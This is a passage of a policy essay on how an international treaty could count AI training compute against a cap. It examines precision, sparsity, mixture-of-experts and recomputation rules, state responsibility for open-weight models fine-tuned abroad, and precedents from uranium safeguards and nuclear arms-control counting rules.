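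Counting all operations equally gives developers a slight incentive to use higher precision. A developer at the cap gets a little more from each operation in 16-bit, but the run takes longer. The slowdown is smaller than the chips' peak speeds suggest. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit made training 1.36 times faster in *Puro-2B* and about 1.5 times faster in *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a model for mathematics and search. In *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), 4-bit training was only about 20% faster than 16-bit. An incentive to train more slowly doesn't undermine a cap. MIRI's rule has the same effect, except that it removes any reason to go beyond 16 bits. Either rule would work, and the choice matters little as long as hardly anyone does most of their training in 32-bit.

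Negotiators should be more careful with extremely short formats. Erben and colleagues discuss BitNet, a design with 1-bit weights that replaces multiplications with additions, and suggest that the 6 in 6PD could fall to as little as 0.16. They derived that figure from the energy BitNet saves. Dropping the multiplication from each multiply-and-add step removes about half the operations, while a factor of 0.16 implies removing 97%. That factor would reduce the example project's pre-training count from 6.3×10^23 FLOP to 1.7×10^22, which seems to conflict with their own rule that all operations count equally.

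### Skipped zeros and advertised speeds

Some chips can skip multiplications by zero. In NVIDIA's version, two of every four weights are zero, so the chip does half as many multiplications. Chipmakers often count the skipped multiplications in the advertised speed, which doubles it. Qualcomm (2025) says it usually quotes the "dense" speed, which leaves them out. The draft treaty's version of TPP also uses the dense speed.

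Most training does not skip zeros in this way. If an inspector used the advertised sparse speed for the 1,000 H100s, the estimate would rise from 1.03×10^24 to 2.05×10^24 FLOP for the same work.

When a developer trains with skipped zeros, Erben and colleagues count only the operations on non-zero weights. For estimates based on chips, they advise using the matching peak speed. If that means the advertised sparse speed, the estimate will include the skipped operations, so a treaty should specify the dense speed. Skipped operations need not be counted just because a sparse model may perform nearly as well as a full one. Other methods also get more from less arithmetic, and a count of operations cannot correct for all of them.

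### Models that use only some of their weights

The same argument arises on a larger scale with mixture-of-experts models. Each expert layer of Nemotron 3 Ultra contains 512 small networks, called experts, and the model selects 22 of them for each token. As a result, only 55 billion of the model's 550 billion parameters are active for any given token. Pre-training on 20 trillion tokens took about 6.6×10^24 FLOP if only active parameters are counted. Counting all the parameters would give 6.6×10^25, which is above the AI Act's threshold instead of below it.

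Erben and colleagues count only active parameters, as does the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The Commission's version of the formula uses total parameters, but it applies only to dense models, which use every parameter for every token.

Inactive weights hold knowledge that the model can use for other tokens, and NVIDIA's developers chose the design partly because it gives better accuracy for each active parameter. A cap would make the design even more attractive. With 10^24 FLOP and 15 trillion tokens, a developer could train a dense model of 11 billion parameters, or one with 11 billion active parameters out of 110 billion. Still, counting the inactive weights would add arithmetic that nobody performed to a developer's total. Governments that consider such models too capable for their compute could lower the cap or restrict the technique directly.

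### Recomputed activations

Repeating the whole forward pass to save memory adds 2PD operations to the usual 6PD, an increase of one third. The Frontier Model Forum leaves these operations out of its count because they do not improve the model, but Casper and colleagues consider the exclusion a loophole.

The exclusion can decide whether a run is legal. Suppose the 1,000 H100s reach 40% utilisation when every operation is counted, and the developer repeats every forward pass. A quarter of the operations are then repeats, and excluding them lowers the total from 1.03×10^24 to 7.7×10^23 FLOP.

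A treaty can exclude recomputation without leaving much room for abuse. The training code shows which calculations the chips repeat, and MIRI's draft requires developers to hand over the code before any monitored run. The treaty could also limit the exemption to one extra forward pass per training token.

### Estimating from chips or from the model's design

The Commission lets developers choose between two ways of estimating compute. The hardware method uses this formula:

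C = N × L × H × U

Training compute can be estimated as N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the average utilisation. In one example, the Commission assumes 50% utilisation and estimates that a developer who used 370,000 H100-hours performed about 6.5×10^23 FLOP. Erben and colleagues give 20–60% as the normal range for language models, which would put the same run between 2.6×10^23 and 7.9×10^23 FLOP. Utilisation is often even lower in reinforcement learning.

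Measuring utilisation does not remove the difficulty, because the result depends on the method:

- In *ZGCM-1*, each H100 performed about 585 trillion operations per second, mostly in 8-bit. The developers report this as 60% utilisation, but they compared it with the 16-bit peak. Against the 8-bit peak it is about 30%, and anyone who combined the 60% with the 8-bit peak would double the total.
- The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% for steady training and 18% once the slow periods after restarts are included. Applying the higher figure to the whole run would overstate its compute by about 17%. Both figures leave out recomputation, which a counter on the chip would include.
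- *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) covers about 30 days of training on 6,144 chips in a mix of 16-, 8- and 4-bit. When engineers switched to 16-bit alone to fix problems, the chips performed about as many operations per second as before. Utilisation rose only because the 16-bit peak is lower.

Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the shortest number format when a run uses several, to avoid undercounting. Inspectors who did this for a run like the third case could greatly overstate the total.

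The architecture method, which for most language models means the 6PD formula, does not require an estimate of utilisation. It undercounts compute on long inputs because the formula leaves out part of the attention mechanism. The European Commission accepts the formula for dense models with many more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. Every current language model meets that condition, since the threshold for a model with 7 billion parameters is 84 billion tokens. Kaplan and colleagues' original condition used the network's width instead of its parameter count, and the width is typically about 4,000 for a model of that size. At around 50,000 tokens, attention would add roughly as much compute to such a model as the formula counts, so a treaty should include a term for it.

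Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models with enough published information. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so some pairs were much further apart. The researchers propose that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. When the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, the geometric mean is about 18% above the lower one.

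The study's annex, however, recommends the harmonic mean, which is slightly lower. This inconsistency could change whether a training run exceeds a cap. If the two estimates were 8.5×10^23 and 1.19×10^24, the geometric mean would be 1.006×10^24, just above the limit, and the harmonic mean would be 9.9×10^23, just below it.

Averaging also assumes that both methods are meant to measure the same thing. Figures from the hardware method often include recomputation and other work that the rules exclude, so averaging would add part of that work back into the total. Erben and colleagues nevertheless prefer the hardware method for regulation, because it is simple and reveals less about the model. For a cap, the architecture method is the better basis for the legal total, with the hardware method as a check.

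### What a 30% margin means at a cap

The Commission asks for estimates accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer that reported 9.9×10^23 FLOP could therefore have used as much as 1.29×10^24 without making an unacceptable error. At a cap of 10^24, the margin produces three ranges:

| Reported estimate | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Up to 7.7×10^23 | The run complied |
| 7.7×10^23 to 1.43×10^24 | Nothing either way |
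| Above 1.43×10^24 | The run exceeded the cap |

The example project, at 8.82×10^23 under the Commission's rule, falls in the middle range. If the treaty gave developers the benefit of the doubt, a developer could report 1.43×10^24 after actually using 1.86×10^24, nearly twice the limit. If the treaty gave them no benefit of the doubt, the effective cap would be 7.7×10^23.

A margin this wide is reasonable for the Commission's purpose, since providers often have to estimate before training ends. A treaty could accept the same margin at the planning stage and require an exact count during the run. Software already tracks how many tokens a model has processed, and the number of active parameters is known, so developers can keep a running total of operations and stop when it reaches the cap. If the treaty set the formula for that total, the parties would have no approximations to argue about.

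Inspectors would still have to trust the token count. If a developer left a quarter of its tokens out of the log, the true total would be 1.33 times the declared one. That is less than the average gap between honest estimates from the two methods, so a chip-based check would not reliably detect the omission. To catch it, inspectors would have to check the logs directly, for example by replaying parts of the run.

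## Which state answers for compute added to foreign or open-weight models

Suppose a company in state A trains a model with 8×10^23 FLOP, within a cap of 10^24, and publishes the weights. A company in state B downloads them and trains the model with another 3×10^23 FLOP. Neither company has exceeded the cap, but the model's lineage total is now 1.1×10^24 FLOP. Under a national law, a regulator would only have to decide which company was responsible. A treaty binds governments, so it also has to specify which government has broken it.

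### Four ways to charge the two states

| Rule | State A | State B | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge B with the addition only | Complies | 3×10^23: complies | Developers can pass a model from country to country |
| Charge B with the whole lineage | Complies | 1.1×10^24: over | B checks where its companies' models come from |
| Charge A for releasing a model so near the limit | In breach | Complies | A restricts publication, and B has little reason to supervise |
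| Charge both | In breach | Over | Both take more care, but A depends on B's conduct |

If B answers only for the compute added there, each new country that trains the model gets its own allowance. Companies in B, C and D could each add 9×10^23 FLOP in turn, and the model would reach 3.5×10^24 FLOP with every state in compliance. The companies would not need to coordinate, but a government that wanted to exceed the cap could easily arrange this with an ally.

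Charging B with the whole lineage removes that advantage, because B's company could add only 2×10^23 FLOP, the same as the original developer in A. But B then depends on a figure from A. If A's developer had declared only 6×10^23, B's company would add 3×10^23, expecting a total of 9×10^23, and exceed the cap without knowing it. The treaty could let B rely on a total that A had certified, and hold A responsible if the certificate was false.

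Holding A responsible because it released the model is harder to defend. A company with enough chips can push any published model over the cap, so A could never be sure of complying. A rival government could put A in breach on purpose, and A could not recall the weights. A could comply with a fixed limit on publication, but the limit would only increase the compute a foreign company must add. If A could publish only models trained with up to 5×10^23 FLOP, the company would need 5×10^23 to reach the cap instead of 2×10^23.

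Counting the added compute against both states gives both a reason to be careful, but it also discourages reporting. If A discovered what B's company had done, A could not complain without revealing its own violation.

### When a state answers for a private company

The International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the general law in its articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, though the UN General Assembly took note of them in December 2001. According to their commentary (International Law Commission, 2007), a state does not normally answer for the conduct of private persons. It does answer for its own organs, even when they disobey orders, so a military laboratory that secretly exceeded the cap would put the state in breach.

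Under article 8, a state also answers for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. This is a demanding test. The International Court of Justice found that the United States had heavily subsidised the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua, but it did not treat everything they did as American conduct, because that would have required effective control of the operations in question. A government that gave B's company cheap chips would therefore probably not be responsible for the training run, while one that ordered the run would be.

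Owning a company does not by itself make a state responsible for what the company does. The International Law Commission treats a state-owned company as separate from the state unless the company exercises governmental authority or the state uses its ownership to achieve a particular result. A government could therefore own an AI developer outright and still deny responsibility for the models the developer trained.

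But a state can be responsible for its own failure to prevent private conduct. In the commentary's example, private individuals seize an embassy. The host state is not responsible for the seizure, but it is responsible if it failed to take the necessary steps to protect the embassy or regain control of it. Lawyers call this a duty of due diligence, which requires reasonable effort, not success. If B required companies to report large runs, inspected them regularly and was deceived anyway, it would have a good defence, and the prohibited model would then exist without any state having broken the treaty.

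Another weakness is that, under article 14, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs. B would not be in breach while its company assembled chips and data for the run, so a treaty also needs duties that apply earlier, such as reporting runs in advance.

A might still be responsible for helping B. Under Article 16, a state that aids another state's wrongful act is responsible only if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be wrongful if it had committed the act itself. The commentary adds that the assisting state must intend to facilitate the act, which the article's text does not require. Moynihan (2016), in a Chatham House paper on assistance in armed conflict and counterterrorism, calls the required degree of knowledge or intent a difficult issue.

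Publishing weights for anyone to use would rarely meet these conditions, particularly when a private company does it. A would be more likely to meet them if its government sent the weights to B's military laboratory, knowing that the laboratory planned to exceed the cap. Even then, A would answer only for its own contribution.

### Duties based on jurisdiction

States can agree to stricter rules than these, and treaties that restrict private industry usually require each party to control what happens in its jurisdiction. Nobody has to prove then that a company acted for its government. The duty also falls on the government that can inspect the site and prosecute the people involved. The United States, for example, passed a law in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to its companies and amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances.

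*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, follows this pattern. A party may not conduct a prohibited training run or permit anyone in its jurisdiction to conduct one. In the example, B would breach the treaty because 3×10^23 FLOP exceeds its separate limit for post-training. But if companies in three states each added 9×10^22 FLOP, the model would reach 1.07×10^24 FLOP without any company exceeding that limit.

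The draft's wording also leaves the standard of care unclear. Its article on training forbids parties to "permit" large runs, while its opening article requires them to prohibit and prevent the development of superintelligence. If a company hides a run, its government has not knowingly permitted it, but has not prevented it either. If only knowing permission counted as a breach, a government might benefit from not looking closely. A treaty should probably treat any run over the cap as a breach by the state where it took place, and take the government's diligence into account when deciding the consequences.

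Rented chips can bring a run under two jurisdictions. Suppose B's company performs half of its additional training at home and half on chips in state C. The first half brings the lineage total to 9.5×10^23 FLOP, which complies. The second half brings it to 1.1×10^24, so the violation occurs in C, although C supplied only 1.5×10^23. C can inspect the chips and switch them off, while B can more easily demand the company's records. The simplest division would make C responsible for the run and B responsible for ensuring that its company disclosed the model's history. C could then refuse any large training job without a certified total.

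The same rule would work when the customer comes from a state outside the treaty. MIRI's draft lets such customers rent chips in member states, where inspectors monitor them, though its notes suggest the parties could ban such rentals.

Training on a non-party's own chips leaves a more serious gap. If state D has not joined the treaty, it breaks no obligation when a company there trains A's model past the cap. A cannot be complicit either, because D has committed no wrongful act. D could also help B exceed the cap without being responsible under article 16, because the cap does not bind D.

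MIRI's draft is meant to keep AI chips and chipmaking equipment away from non-parties. It would also allow sabotage or military action against those states as a last resort, on grounds of self-defence. A less drastic measure would forbid parties to assist foreign training that would be illegal at home. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar rule, under which nuclear-weapon states may not "assist, encourage, or induce" other states to acquire nuclear weapons. MIRI's draft includes such a clause for banned research, but not in its article on training.

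A model that passed through D could later return to a member state. D would have no duty to certify how much compute its company had added, so the model's total training compute might be unknown. The parties could give such models the same small fixed allowance for further training as older models that lack reliable records.

### Whether an exemption for open models survives in a treaty

Casper and colleagues propose an exemption for free, open resources, and under that exemption B's company would count only its own 3×10^23 FLOP. Their proposal is for national rules that trigger extra oversight, and their two reasons for it are weaker under an international cap.

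One argument for not counting an open model's original training compute is that the records are unreliable, but a treaty could require a certified total with each new release. The other is that open models provide a "zero-effort floor" of capability that anyone can reach. A regulator deciding which companies need more oversight can reasonably ignore what everyone already has, but a cap limits how capable any model may become, so the starting capability matters. In the example, B's company starts with a model trained on 8×10^23 FLOP and adds enough compute to exceed the limit.

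The exception for a developer's own releases from the previous six months or so would not apply here, because A's and B's companies have no connection. Negotiators could extend it by treating all developers in one state as a single developer, but two allied states could still take turns training the same model. The six-month limit also makes little sense under a cap, since a model doesn't become less capable while its developer waits.

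Casper and colleagues recognise that a small amount of further development can substantially change a highly capable model. They suggest that regulators might want special rules for open models that have already passed a threshold. A's model is still below the cap when B's company downloads it, so such rules would not apply.

A national exemption also doesn't protect a state if the treaty lacks one. Under article 3 of the International Law Commission's articles, an act can breach international law even if it is lawful at home. B's parliament could adopt the exemption and B's company could follow it, but B would still breach a treaty that counted the full lineage.

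An exemption for new open models therefore does not work under a cap. Without it, universities and small companies could still use the remaining 2×10^23 FLOP to train a 7-billion-parameter version of A's model on about 4.8 trillion more tokens. A narrower exemption could still cover free software and old web text, where nobody could calculate the compute.

### Obligations that follow uranium

Nuclear suppliers already attach conditions to material that crosses several borders and changes form on the way. Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Safeguards* traces this practice to Canada's reaction to India's 1974 nuclear test, which used material from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. Australia then adopted a similar system for its uranium. It exports uranium only to partners that have signed a bilateral agreement, according to ASNO, its safeguards office.

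According to DFAT's *Safeguards on Australian Uranium Exports*, from a government report for 2000–01, the agreements cover "Australian obligated nuclear material", which includes both the uranium and any plutonium that reactors make from it. The buyer may use the material only for peaceful purposes and needs Australia's consent to pass it to another country, reprocess it, or enrich it to 20% or more uranium-235. Japanese buyers might have their uranium converted in Canada, enriched in France and reprocessed in Britain, and the obligations would apply throughout.

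Processors routinely mix uranium from different countries, and nobody can tell the atoms apart afterwards. Accountants deal with this through two principles:

- **Equivalence:** when Australian uranium loses its separate identity in a mixture, an equal quantity of the mixture takes on the Australian obligations. The holder cannot substitute material of lower quality.
- **Proportionality:** when a plant or reactor processes a mixture, the obligated share of the product matches the obligated share of the input. If 30% of the uranium in a batch of fuel is Australian and a reactor makes a tonne of plutonium from it, 300 kilograms of the plutonium is Australian-obligated.

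The Parliament of Australia's *Equivalence and Proportionality* compares this to a bank, where depositors expect the right balance but not the same notes and coins they paid in.

Several countries can attach obligations to the same nuclear material. If a plant in the United States enriches Australian uranium, the product also carries American obligations, and its holder must satisfy both agreements. Governments impose these duties through their own laws. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Restrictions on the use of Australian-obligated source material*, for example, carries out part of the agreement with Australia. Partners also send Australia regular reports, and ASNO's *Output 1.3* concluded that all Australian-obligated material was satisfactorily accounted for.

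A cap could use the same kind of label. A's model would keep its certified total of 8×10^23 FLOP wherever it went, and B would add its company's compute to the record. A company that wanted to make a large addition would need consent, probably from the treaty's technical body rather than from A, which might refuse for commercial reasons. Inspectors might have an advantage over nuclear inspectors, because a fine-tuned model's weights usually remain similar to the original's. If they suspected a false label, they could compare the two sets of weights, though this would not work for a student model trained from scratch on the original's outputs.

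The comparison fails because weights can be copied without limit. A tonne of uranium sold to one buyer is no longer available to another, so the obligations can be divided along with the material. If 1,000 companies download A's model, dividing the compute proportionally would assign each copy only 8×10^20 FLOP, but every copy is as capable as the original, so each has to carry the full amount.

Copying also removes the main check on the accounts. Australia can compare what it shipped with what its partners report, after allowing for losses and consumption, and investigate any difference. Secretly copying a model leaves the original in place, so the accounts would show no shortfall. Australia's agreements also provide for removing the material if a partner breaks the rules, but a state that published a model's weights would have no list of recipients and no way to get every copy back.

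## How strategic arms treaties counted weapons

Negotiators of strategic arms treaties often had to limit things that were harder to inspect than the uranium that nuclear suppliers track and can weigh, such as the warheads inside a missile's nose cone. They relied on counting rules, some of which assigned a weapon a fixed count without anyone looking inside it. Governments designed weapons around these rules and argued over them for decades. Several of the arguments resemble those that a training-compute cap would cause.

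### The Washington Naval Treaty: displacement without fuel

In 1922 five powers agreed to limit the size of their warships. The *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924) sets a maximum of 35,000 tons for a new battleship and 10,000 tons for smaller warships such as cruisers.

A ship displaces more water the more it carries, so the negotiators defined "standard displacement" as the weight of a ship ready for sea, with its crew, ammunition and stores, but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. No ship ever sailed in this condition, as Naval Gazing (2018) points out, but the definition was a useful compromise. A cruiser built to cross the Pacific needed far more fuel than one built for the Mediterranean. If fuel had counted, the American navy would have had to give up guns or armour to carry it.

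Excluding recomputed activations from a compute count is like excluding fuel from a ship's counted tonnage, and it avoids penalizing developers whose hardware has little memory. But recomputation does not improve a model, while fuel made a ship more useful. A cruiser carrying 2,500 tons of fuel could leave port at 12,500 tons and still count as 10,000.

Designers treated the limits as targets. Navies built so many cruisers at the treaty maximum, about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, that people called them treaty cruisers. Some ships were heavier than the treaty permitted, and Naval Gazing considers Japan's Mogami class probably the worst case.

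Older ships kept their existing tonnage ratings. Britain could keep the battlecruiser Hood, at 41,200 tons. A compute treaty might similarly let people keep models trained above the cap. The parties could also add up to 3,000 tons to each retained ship, but only for protection against air and submarine attack. This allowance was about 9% of the limit for a new battleship. MIRI's draft treaty has a similar allowance for further training of an older model, set at 10% of the cap. The United States used the naval clause to build the aircraft carriers Lexington and Saratoga at about 36,000 tons, 3,000 tons over the treaty's limit for them. A compute treaty should therefore state that developers cannot use an allowance for old models to enlarge new ones.

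### SALT II: launchers counted by type

By the 1970s, a single missile could carry several warheads and send each to a different target. American and Soviet satellites could photograph missile silos and submarines but not the warheads inside. SALT II, formally the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* of 1979, therefore limited launchers and bombers rather than warheads. The limit for each side was 2,400 in total, falling to 2,250 in 1981. Within that total, at most 1,320 could be launchers for multiple-warhead missiles or bombers with long-range cruise missiles.

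The negotiators used each launcher type's test history to decide whether it belonged in the smaller group, launchers for multiple-warhead missiles. If one launcher of a type had fired a multiple-warhead missile in a test, every launcher of that type counted, whatever it held. The treaty also counted every launcher in two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, where silos for single-warhead missiles looked much like those for multiple-warhead missiles.

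A separate rule capped the number of warheads on each existing type of land-based missile at the most tested on that type by May 1979. For the American Minuteman III the cap was seven, although the United States had never deployed it with more than three and promised not to do so. In later tests, each time a missile performed the manoeuvre for releasing a warhead, it counted as having released one. Otherwise, a government could have practised releasing ten warheads while actually releasing only six.

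A lineage count resembles the type rule, because every copy of a model carries the same total whatever its owner uses it for. SALT II also defined when a modified missile became a new type. Each side could introduce only one new type of land-based missile. A missile counted as new if its length, diameter or weight differed by more than 5% from an older type's, or if it had a different number of stages or kind of propellant.

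Despite the precise cut-off, a dispute arose because the Americans had to estimate Soviet missiles' dimensions from a distance. The treaty never entered into force, and President Reagan abandoned its limits in 1986. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a research and advocacy group, lists a second new Soviet missile, the SS-25, and the encryption of test-flight data among his reasons. The Soviet government said the SS-25 was a modernised version of an older missile. A percentage cut-off for fine-tuning could cause a similar dispute if inspectors could not measure the original model's compute.

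### START I: fixed numbers and discounts

START I, signed in 1991, limited warheads as well as launchers. Each side could have up to 1,600 missiles and bombers carrying up to 6,000 warheads, but the warhead total was calculated. The attribution rule in the US State Department's *START Treaty* assigns a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, so no one has to count the warheads on a particular missile.

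For existing missiles, the parties wrote the numbers into an accompanying document. A new type received the largest number of warheads with which its owner had tested it. To stop a government from testing a large missile with very few warheads and adding more later, many new types also had a minimum:

minimum warheads = (40% of throw-weight) ÷ (weight of the lightest warhead tested), rounded down

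Throw-weight is roughly the weight of warheads and related equipment that a missile can carry. A missile with a throw-weight of 4,000 kilograms and warheads of 300 kilograms each would count as carrying at least five warheads, even if its owner had tested it with only two. Inspectors could similarly count a data centre as having used at least a set share of the computation its chips could perform at peak speed.

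Bombers were counted more leniently than missiles because they take hours to reach their targets and are less suited to a surprise attack. The first 150 American bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads each, and the first 180 Soviet ones as eight. Each additional bomber counted as the number of missiles it was equipped to carry. Bombers with other nuclear weapons counted as one warhead each. If 150 American bombers had each carried 20 cruise missiles, the SALT II maximum for existing types, only 1,500 of their 3,000 missiles would have counted.

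The parties could also lower the number of warheads attributed to some missiles, by up to four per missile and 1,250 in total at any one time. If a party lowered a missile's number by more than two, it had to destroy the platform that held the warheads and fit a new one. A developer that wanted to subtract a discarded branch from a model's compute total would find it much harder to prove that the branch was gone, since it could keep a copy of the deleted weights.

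Russia wanted the next treaty, the Moscow Treaty of 2002, to include definitions and counting rules like those in START, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control*, but it contained none. It required each side to have between 1,700 and 2,200 warheads by the end of 2012 and left each government to decide which warheads to count.

### New START: warheads counted one by one

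New START, which took effect in 2011, counted the warheads actually on each missile. It limited each side to 1,550 warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Inspectors could visit bases to check the declared number of warheads on a missile. A compute treaty could work similarly if developers declared their token counts and inspectors checked a sample by replaying parts of the training.

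Each bomber counted as one warhead, no matter how many it could carry. Suppose a country has 100 missiles of a new type that it has tested with seven warheads but loaded with three, and 50 bombers that can each carry 20 cruise missiles. The treaties would count this force very differently, using the American figure for START I:

| Counting rule | Missiles | Bombers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II, launchers and bombers | 100 | 50 | 150 |
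| START I, attributed warheads | 700 | 500 | 1,200 |
| New START, counted warheads | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Weapons carried with every bomber full | 300 | 1,000 | 1,300 |

The New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* argued that cutting the warhead limit by one-third would not necessarily shrink either country's stock of warheads. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation defended the rule that counted each bomber as one warhead. It argued that the rule could overstate the number deployed, because bombers do not normally sit on the runway with nuclear weapons aboard. It also pointed out that START I had discounted bombers too, and that years of inspections under that treaty had taught the Americans a good deal about what Russian bombers could carry. Both sides had a point, because the right number depends on whether the limit concerns weapons ready to launch or weapons a country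 could soon load. A training-compute cap that exempts inference raises the same difficulty when a developer can quickly use its inference chips for training.

The two sides later disagreed over whether converted weapons still counted. To meet the limit of 800, the United States altered 56 missile launchers on submarines and 41 B-52 bombers so that they could no longer use nuclear weapons. The treaty set procedures for conversion and allowed inspections of the results, but from 2018 Russia said it could not confirm that the changes were irreversible. The United States had declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers, so counting the 97 disputed ones would have raised its total to 897. The governments had a commission for settling such questions but had not settled this one when the treaty expired.

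### After New START

New START allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which the parties used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. By August there was no dialogue, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Moscow had offered to keep the old limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China.

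In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said that US-Russian arms-control talks should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). When the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

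China has little reason to accept limits on its nuclear weapons now. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. A state whose AI developers were behind might likewise resist a compute cap, particularly if its rivals could keep models trained before the treaty.

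### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty: a limit that nobody could measure exactly

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons above 150 kilotons, equal to 150,000 tons of TNT. The negotiators left the number to their leaders. In *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), a Soviet negotiator recalls expecting a figure of 100 to 300 kilotons, because a limit that allowed one-megaton tests would have been hard to justify abroad.

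Weapon designers could not predict exactly how large an explosion would be, so the two governments agreed that one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year would not violate the treaty. Either side could still ask for consultations about them. This allowance covered errors in predicting a test's yield, not errors in measuring it afterwards. *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, gives the understanding in full.

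The governments never defined a "slight" breach. In 1976 Scowcroft, President Ford's national security adviser, told officials not to commit the United States to a specific size of permissible breach (*Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*). He also confirmed that the country would test weapons with design yields up to the full 150-kiloton limit, which left no margin for error. If such weapons exceeded their design yield as often as they fell short, about half the tests designed for exactly 150 kilotons would have broken the limit.

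Measuring the other side's tests was harder. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could estimate the size of a large explosion to within a factor of about 1.5. Calibrating the instruments with tests of known size could reduce this to 1.3. Critics of the treaty used a factor of two, and the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) argued that a legal 150-kiloton test could look like a 300-kiloton one. The table applies the same factors to a training run exactly at a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

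| Uncertainty | Possible readings for a 150-kiloton test | Possible readings for a 10^24 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.3 | 115 to 195 kilotons | 7.7×10^23 to 1.3×10^24 |
| Factor of 1.5 | 100 to 225 kilotons | 6.7×10^23 to 1.5×10^24 |
| Factor of 2 | 75 to 300 kilotons | 5×10^23 to 2×10^24 |

The two standard ways of estimating training compute differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, so a cap would begin with about the same uncertainty as the test ban. The European Commission's 30% margin for estimates is similar.

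In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) replied that the yield estimates were too high because they did not properly allow for differences between the test sites. The same explosion produces a stronger or weaker seismic signal depending on the rock around it. Inspectors could make a similar mistake by assuming the same chip utilisation for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

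According to van der Vink and Paine, opponents of a test ban also exploited this uncertainty by misrepresenting the errors in seismic monitoring and then presenting them as a fatal flaw. For more than a decade, the two countries observed the limit without ratifying the treaty. It entered into force in December 1990, after they had agreed to more intrusive checks. They could measure the shock wave with instruments near the explosion for tests planned above 50 kilotons, a third of the limit, and carry out on-site inspections for tests planned above 35 kilotons.

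### Which lessons carry over to compute

Warheads come in whole numbers, and launchers are large objects that inspectors can revisit. Training compute is continuous, so a developer can exceed a cap by as little as a tenth of a percent, and it can also divide the work among several sites. The trained weights remain afterward, but they contain no record of how many operations produced them.

The SALT and START treaties limited totals across hundreds of weapons, so attributing too many warheads to one type could partly offset attributing too few to another. If a cap applies to each model separately, a single counting error can determine whether a project is legal. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is a closer precedent because it limited the yield of each explosion, and yield, like training compute, is a continuous quantity. However, seismometers can detect a large explosion from thousands of kilometres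 away, while a training run in an undeclared building may go unnoticed.

Attribution rules should work better for chips than for models. Chips come in a limited number of types with known peak speeds, and inspectors can count them. Pistillo and Villalobos would apply something like SALT II's type rule to models by regulating any student model whose teacher is above a threshold. Ord's lower threshold for models trained to reason is also a type rule. Erben and colleagues prefer to count the operations performed. Their approach seems better for new models, because a developer can create a new kind of model in weeks and nothing visible distinguishes it from others. Governments needed years to develop a new missile and had to test it in flight, where other governments could watch.

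For older models with missing records, a fixed number may be the only practical choice. It would sometimes be unfair, like the SALT II rule that counted the Minuteman III missile as having seven warheads when it carried three.

A compute treaty can also adopt discounts like those in arms treaties, provided that it limits them. START I's discount for cruise-missile bombers stopped at 150 American and 180 Soviet aircraft, which limited how much either side could gain by moving warheads from missiles to bombers. Developers can move work between categories much faster than governments can build bombers, so a compute treaty would need similar ceilings, such as exempting at most one repeated forward pass per training token.

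The dispute over converted launchers shows the risk of exemptions that depend on a change being permanent. Inspectors can at least examine an altered submarine tube, but operators can switch chips from inference to training with new software, and nobody can prove that no copy of a deleted model exists. A treaty should therefore not let a developer lower a model's compute total by promising to delete part of its history.

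The test ban's allowance for slight breaches is less necessary for compute. Nobody can stop a nuclear explosion at 150 kilotons, but a developer can keep a running total and stop training at the cap. Poor forecasting would therefore be a weak excuse for exceeding it. Some tolerance for honest counting errors would still help, but the treaty should state how much error it allows. A vague tolerance might make agreement easier, but rivals could later interpret it to suit themselves.

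Calibration may be the most useful idea to borrow. Before the cap took effect, each side could run several agreed training jobs on its own chips, with known numbers of operations, while the other side recorded power use and running time. Inspectors would then have evidence of how much power and time normal work takes on those chips. They would have to repeat the calibration for new chips and training methods, unlike at a nuclear test site, where the rock stays the same.

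Compute treaties would also need to be revised more often. The Washington Naval Treaty provided for a conference after eight years to consider technical developments. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, after eight years a training run at the cap would produce a model as capable as one that would have taken about 6,600 times as much compute at the start. Negotiators would have to update the limit every year or so, and any party unhappy with the counting rules could refuse to agree to an update unless they were changed.
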